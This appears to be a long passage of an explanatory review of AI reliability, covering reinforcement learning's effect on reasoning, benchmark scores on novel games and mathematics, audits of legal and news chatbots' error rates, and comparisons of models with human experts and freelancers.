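Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few token choices account for most of the single-attempt gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, their base model solved 10.0% in one attempt and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Just making it begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised the rate to 13.2%.

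These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new methods if the model already has the parts and sometimes gets a reward for combining them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can fail on even very simple combinations when the base model is poor. All the experiments used small models, so they do not show the limit for the largest ones.

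The dispute matters less for error rates than it appears, because most users get one answer rather than 256, and nobody doubts that this training improves the first answer. Even Yue and colleagues found that the share of wrong first answers fell from 90% to 72%.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar problems, launched a set of small turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

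ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
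| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model therefore lost points in the standard setup mostly because it lost track of its earlier work, not because the games were unfamiliar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

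The setup also affects how much progress the scores show. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard setup. Astra's 62.7% on that setup is the fair comparison, and it is still a large improvement. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with its reasoning preserved.

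ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games. Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, which probably makes it harder to beat, but it does not show how often people failed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks fail once a case is far from their training examples. Some of the games are public, so developers could have trained on similar ones, but the scores in the table come from games that ARC Prize does not make public. Astra also worked out rules as it played and recorded them in its own compact notation. One note, "retract10 to2", is an instruction for moving one of the game's mechanisms.

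Marcus (2026) replied in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model appeared to be a genuine advance. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra built them. He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games are a limited test, because their rules are fixed and their goals are well defined.

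Some of OpenAI's own results still fit the outlier argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models turned known software flaws into working attacks. Because the models might have been trained on descriptions of older flaws, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that had become known in the previous three months.

| Model | Original test | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
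| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models did much worse on the recent flaws. Familiarity with the older flaws may explain part of the drop, but the newer ones may also have been harder to exploit. Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the new test, a proportionally far larger lead than on the old one, so its progress cannot be due only to remembering old flaws.

### New mathematics

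Mathematics provides even clearer cases of answers that were not in the training data. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

A month after Astra's launch, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the manuscripts gave solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt.

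Like the Riemann proof, these results refute the claim that language models are strictly limited to their training data, but they do not show a low error rate. The model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems, and someone who picked a problem at random would probably have got nothing useful.

That 9% is not a fair measure of reliability either. Few mathematicians could have made progress on 372 research problems, and a failed attempt is harmless if the model reports the failure. The totals do not show how many of the roughly 3,600 other attempts ended in a false proof and how many ended with the model reporting that it had found none. More manuscripts may also have serious errors than the three (0.4%) that were withdrawn.

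The best models can now have low error rates on problems whose answers the examiners already know. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a test of advanced mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, Astra scored only 57.2%, even with tools. A model can therefore be very reliable on difficult new problems in one field and much less reliable on a broader test.

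### What a proof checker adds

A checker can make the output of an unreliable model reliable by discarding its failures. Suppose a model's proofs are correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct proof and a share w of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is then

(1 − p)w / (p + (1 − p)w).

| Wrong proofs the checker accepts, w | Model right 50% of the time | Right 10% | Right 1% |
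|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 25% | 75% | 97% |

If a model's proofs are right 1% of the time, it needs about 100 attempts per correct proof, and a perfect checker will reject all the wrong ones. But if the checker accepts one wrong proof in 100, about half the proofs that pass are wrong, so harder problems, which the model gets right less often, need a more accurate checker.

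Lean, the proof-checking language, comes very close to the top row of the table. The remaining risk is that the formal statement it checks may not match the problem the mathematician had in mind. A person has to compare the two, though this usually takes far less work than checking the proof. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check. For the other 400 or so, readers had to rely on people or other models to find mistakes.

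Models are much weaker checkers. In the FACTS experiments on supplied documents, GPT-5 accepted about a third of the answers that people had rejected, which corresponds to the bottom row. If it accepted wrong answers to difficult problems at the same rate, most of the answers it approved would be wrong.

Some tasks outside mathematics have a built-in check. A game shows when a level is complete, and an attack on software either works or does not. *SARL* (2026) calls the lack of such checks a "bottleneck of verifiability" for reinforcement learning in fields where the right answer is ambiguous.

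The toll-receipt question, like most everyday questions, has no such check. To verify the advice, a program would have to understand what payroll and the toll agency each need, which is exactly what makes the question hard. Retrieval may not help either, because often no document covers an unusual combination of circumstances. The user then has to judge the answer, and may not discover a mistake until the agency refuses the refund.

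## Audits of systems in public use

In an audit, testers check the answers a customer would get from a finished product, usually one with its own search system. In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the model, its instructions and the documents it could read. Audits since 2024 have reported error rates from under 5% to over 50%. These rates are usually shares of all answers, whereas Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate excludes correct answers from the total.

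### Legal research tools

Retrieval should work well in law, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, keep huge databases of cases and statutes. Both companies sell chatbots that search their databases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools failed:

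- 80 were general legal questions, some of them from bar exam practice material.
- 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed.
- 22 contained a false premise, such as the idea that a pedestrian could face theft charges for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support a key claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

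| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

With about 200 questions, the hallucination figures have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points.

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that it did so on 43% of the questions. Retrieval seems to have helped, but some of the difference arose because the tools answered fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its responses, Westlaw's tool in 44% and Practical Law's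 in 46%. The comparison may also be a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. At a constant error rate per word, Lexis+ AI would make a mistake in about 26% of its answers if they were as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

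The tools' misleading answers rarely involved invented cases. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it described a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the company's narrow sense. Westlaw's tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is legally impossible. It also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system hides citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law but keeps the sentences that depend on them, which would make the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

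Better retrieval alone would not have prevented all the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those by Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations.

The results only weakly support the idea that errors concentrate on unusual questions. Hallucination rates were slightly higher for local or recently changed law, but were also high for general questions like those on bar exams. All the tools handled the false premises well except Practical Law's, which mostly refused to answer.

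Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and warn that their figures do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. Thomson Reuters objected that they had used Practical Law for research on primary law, "which is not its intended use" (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The objection is fair, because Practical Law's tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. But the company had refused the researchers access to its main Westlaw tool three times. It gave them access after they published their first results, and the Westlaw tool did worse than the Practical Law one.

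### Later evidence on legal tools

The vendors have since released new products, including CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters and Protégé from LexisNexis. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't show how often this happens, though Magesh and colleagues found many errors of the same kind.

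The benchmarking company Vals AI ran a larger test for its *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy on the questions they answered. ChatGPT, searching the open web, scored 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing suitable sources.

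Answers could also lose marks for omissions, so the missing 20% is not a hallucination rate. The scores may overstate the products' performance, since each question came with a hint about which body of law to search. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT did equally well on these and the other questions.

The Vals test shows that by July 2025 a general chatbot with web search could answer most of a law firm's research questions correctly. It can't show whether Westlaw and LexisNexis have improved, because Vals let vendors withdraw before publication and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing.

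*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This rise does not show that the tools got worse, because more lawyers may be using AI or courts may be noticing more mistakes.

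### Answers about the news

News is a harder subject for retrieval than settled law because the right answer can change within hours. The largest study of it by broadcasters is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the answers in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025.

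Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. On each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
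| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Sourcing problems were more common, partly because the category includes answers that give no sources, even if they are entirely accurate. Gemini also raised the overall figure a great deal, and without it the figure would have been about 34%.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as a serious source and altered a quotation from it. Gemini also linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

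The testers began each question by asking the assistants to use the testers' own broadcaster's material where possible. Most people don't ask for news this way, and the request may have caused some of the sourcing errors by steering the assistants towards one outlet.

The share of flawed answers varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, a number that was already fixed. This difference fits the first part of the ceiling claim, since the death toll was still changing and a model can't have learned the latest figure in training. But some of the other difficult questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, have no agreed answer, so changing facts were not the only cause.

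The BBC had published the results of a similar test in February 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second, though the comparison is approximate because the team changed its method between rounds. The assistants refused 3% of questions in the first round and 0.5% in the second, which covered all the broadcasters, so the improvement is not explained by more refusals.

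A larger audit followed in 2026. Forum AI, an evaluation company whose founders include former journalists, put 3,136 prompts to each of four chatbots and reported the results in *Introducing NewsBench*. The prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error that a checker could verify. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

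Many of these errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by one day, but others were large. Gemini gave the increase in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

Claude had the best average score for source quality, but more than four in ten of its answers contained an error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. That count includes political slant and citations of foreign state media, so it does not measure factual error.

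### Asking again on another day

Most auditors ask a product each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The charity reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics.

Chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules. In a few cases the answer changed from one day to the next, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

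These faults call for different remedies. A user can catch an inconsistent answer by asking twice, which is how the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues works. An outdated answer may be the same every time, so the user or the system has to find a newer document and recognise that it replaces the old one. Because of the national differences, a document that is correct for England can produce a wrong answer for someone in Scotland. This closely resembles the legal tools' error of citing law from the wrong court.

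In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online, just before publishing its articles on them. It found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the trial does not provide an error rate.

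Full Fact repeated its questions after the articles had appeared. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models did not.

This before-and-after test comes close to isolating what retrieval needs, which is a published page that settles the question. When a rumour is new, there may be no such page, and the model has to judge the evidence itself. Once someone has checked the rumour and published the result, a search can bring the model up to that person's level on that one question. Some of the models still failed at that point, even though the task was easier.

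OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface rather than the consumer products. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so the result does not show how the website would have answered when the rumours were new.

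### OpenAI's own measurements

Outside auditors have to guess what people ask a chatbot, but its developer can see the actual prompts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published error rates for several models on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
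| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

GPT-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3, an earlier reasoning model. It made nearly as many correct claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying much less. All four models could browse, so browsing alone does not explain the difference.

These figures are the best evidence here on everyday use, but they provide little information about rare questions. If 2% of prompts concerned obscure facts and a model got half of those wrong, they would add only one percentage point to its overall error rate. A model with an error rate of 4.8% could therefore still fail often on the questions that the ceiling claim is about.

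OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the specific error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so error rates on them should be much higher than in normal use. Comparing a rate from this test with GPT-5-thinking's 4.8% would not show how much the models have improved, because the earlier test sampled ordinary prompts, most of which a good model answers correctly, while this one started from known failures.

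Testing on flagged conversations can also distort a comparison between two models. If two models are each wrong in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones, a test on the first model's errors would give the first an error rate of 100% and the second 0%, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI does not say which earlier models' users flagged the conversations. If Sol was among those models, the test probably exaggerates Astra's lead. Users also flag only the mistakes they notice. They are more likely to notice a wrong fact about their own town than a wrong birthday for someone they had never heard of, so the set may contain few truly obscure facts.

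Even the headline figure changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the launch announcement to show that Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is most of a rate near 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test.

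### Why the published rates differ

The table lists the main results in order. The dates are when the testers collected the answers, except for OpenAI, NewsBench and the last row, where they are when the results came out.

| Audit | Products | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | Major factual error | 4.8% |
| NewsBench, 2026 | ChatGPT | Any verifiable error | 9% |
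| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | Lexis+ AI | False statement or unsupported citation | 17% |
| EBU, 2025 | Four assistants | Significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| NewsBench, 2026 | Four chatbots | Any verifiable error | 30% |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | False statement or unsupported citation | 33% |
| EBU, 2025 | Four assistants | Any significant issue | 45% |
| BBC, published February 2025 | Four assistants | Any significant issue | 51% |

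The audits chose their questions in different ways. OpenAI sampled what people typed, while Magesh and colleagues looked for questions that would be hard for a lawyer. Within the EBU audit, the rate ranged from 9% to 48% depending on the question, so asking only about the World Cup or only about trade wars would have led to very different conclusions about the same four products. Most of the audits also did not put their questions to people, so a high rate may partly reflect a hard question.

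One wrong claim can fail a whole answer, as on the FACTS test with supplied documents. OpenAI reported that about 13% of o3's claims were incorrect, but 22% of its answers contained a major error, even though the second figure leaves out minor mistakes. Counting errors by answer also penalises products that write long answers, as Westlaw's did.

Error rates depend on how serious a mistake must be to count. In the EBU study, 45% of answers had a significant issue, but 81% had an issue of some kind. OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for GPT-5-thinking would also be much higher if it included small errors. The model made about 7.5 claims per answer, and 4.5% of those claims were incorrect. If the errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but a model can still have a rate of 5% under one definition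 and perhaps 20% or more under another. NewsBench counted a slightly wrong share price as an error, but OpenAI might well have classed it as minor.

**Graders.** Suppose a share p of answers is flawed, and a grader catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. The measured error rate is then

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

If graders catch 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flag 10% of sound ones, a product with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 14%, while a true rate of 50% would be measured correctly. Grading mistakes therefore matter most for the best products. NewsBench used AI judges that agreed with expert consensus 86% of the time. They flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so they probably rejected few sound ones but may have missed errors. Human graders also differ, as the 15% disagreement in the legal study shows. Some graders also have an interest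 in the result. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and OpenAI was measuring its own products.

Even a good audit goes out of date quickly. The BBC's rate fell by 14 points between two rounds published eight months apart. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in spring 2024, and the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), reported the same results a year later. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cited their figure of one query in six as evidence about legal research systems. In November, more than two years after the tests, Blake presented the numbers as the findings of a 2025 study.

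## Comparisons with human error rates

The ceiling claim holds only if corrected models make more errors than a reliable person would on the same questions. Whether they do depends on who the person is and what they can consult. "Human-level" can refer to an average person answering from memory, a person with a search engine, a specialist, or a specialist whose work is reviewed by a colleague. On the same test, a model can make fewer errors than one of these and far more than another.

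### Specialists and people with a search engine

The science test GPQA shows how far apart these standards can be. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions and tried to make them hard to answer even with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had a doctorate in the field, or were studying for one, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use any website.

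Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, they score k + (1 − k)/4. The non-specialists' score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the specialists' 65% to knowing 53%. Capable non-specialists were still far behind the specialists after half an hour of searching.

Model developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. They often compare these scores with the experts' 65%, as Artificial Analysis does, but that figure comes from the full set. The subset includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so those experts' results on it would overstate their accuracy. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting new experts with doctorates for the launch of its o1 model.

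| Who answered | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full set | 34% |
| Experts | Full set | 65% |
| Experts, leaving out questions they later found flawed | Full set | 74% |
| OpenAI's new experts, 2024 | Diamond | 70% |
| GPT-4, at the test's release | Diamond | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, by Google's figures, 2025 | Diamond | 92% |

When the test came out, GPT-4 was only slightly better than the non-experts. Models now beat individual specialists by a wide margin. The questions have been public for years, which may have helped the models, and nobody reviewed the experts' answers. Still, this comparison clearly favours models on difficult science questions with short, definite answers.

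### Human error in factual work

When Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, their test of popular misconceptions, in 2021, they rated 94% of human answers as truthful, compared with 58% for the best model, a version of GPT-3. About 7% of the human answers were truthful but uninformative, as "I don't know" would be, leaving 87% that were both truthful and informative. This human baseline is a poor standard for judging current models, because their developers have had years to train on the questions.

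Professional writing also contains many errors. For a 2005 study, the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources for local news and feature stories. They found errors in 61% of the stories. The NewsBench audit found factual errors in 30% of chatbot answers, but this doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers. Maier's respondents knew the events firsthand and could object to a reporter's emphasis as well as to a wrong date, while NewsBench counted only errors that a checker could verify. The two studies also covered different subjects and texts of different lengths.

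In a 2024 study of long model-written answers, Wei and colleagues built an automated checker that splits an answer into separate claims and has a language model look up each one with Google. The checker agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and found that the checker was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19.

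If that sample is typical, the annotators misjudged at least 21% of all claims and the checker at least 5%, not counting claims on which both made the same mistake. The checker also cost about a twentieth as much. But the annotators worked from Wikipedia, while the checker could search the whole web. Marcus objected at the time that beating poorly paid crowd workers is not the same as beating professional fact-checkers. The result suggests that the checker is more accurate than a hurried person with limited sources, but it doesn't show whether the checker is more accurate than a specialist.

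In the Vals AI test of legal research, lawyers working without AI scored about 70% for accuracy, roughly ten points less than ChatGPT and the three specialist tools scored on the same questions. A law firm would normally have a second lawyer review important research, so the test shows that these products could match a lawyer's first answer, but not that they could match the advice a client would finally receive.

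### Whole projects

Most jobs involve more than answering questions. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as designing a product or developing a game. Agents are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. The researchers bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes the brief, the files needed for the job and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

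An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare their work, and the agent succeeds if its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

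Fable fails on about 59% of these projects. The freelancers have a perfect record only because their own work sets the standard, and a second freelancer given the same briefs would sometimes fall short of it. On each project, at least one of two workers matches or beats the other, so two equally good workers would each reach the other's standard on at least half of the projects. Parity therefore requires a score of at least 50%, and more if there are ties. Fable's score of about 41% is still too low, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

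The freelancers chose which past work to sell, so the standard may be higher than their average work. But the researchers left out projects that required talking to other people, which probably helped the agents. An agent can also fail because of an ugly design or a missing file, so the index measures a much broader kind of reliability than factual accuracy.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's general index of ability.

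Models do best against people when software can check the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, much as GPT-6 Astra did against the public on unfamiliar games. Models did worse than people on the study's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Staff at METR, the nonprofit that ran the tests, considered none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

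The time limit can also reverse a result. In an older experiment, METR had 61 machine-learning experts and several AI agents work on the same seven research problems. All the agents did better than the people when each had two hours, but the people did better than the best agents when each had eight hours.

### Success half the time

METR's best-known measure compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works. As of 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

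A worker who failed at half of such tasks would not be called reliable, and the horizon shrinks quickly when the required success rate rises. METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make b about 0.8. Continuing the curve gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

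The half-minute figure is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also be wrong in this range. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that fails a fifth of 25-minute tasks may therefore fail nearly as large a share of three-minute ones.

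Time horizons at 80% success are growing too. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos in May 2026. That is about seven times GPT-5's in August 2025, though METR revised its tasks between those dates.

A model with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, gives a similar breakdown for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, so a user could safely delegate those four if they knew which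 ones they were.

The human times are uncertain as well. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had done only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, so the horizon doesn't reflect how often people fail. A task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

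METR's contractors are skilled and have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than people who already know a project. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In most cases where agents worked for four to eight hours and succeeded, people had stepped in at least once (Fortune, 2026).

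Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to criticise forecasts based on METR's trend. One such forecast puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio overstates the conflict with METR, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation rather than a result from METR's own tests. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible, and a person would fail at those too.

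### Doing the same task again

Reliability also means getting the same result when a task is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks: GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each model five times on every task, and they also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

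The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is accurate, since a model that always fails also scores 1.

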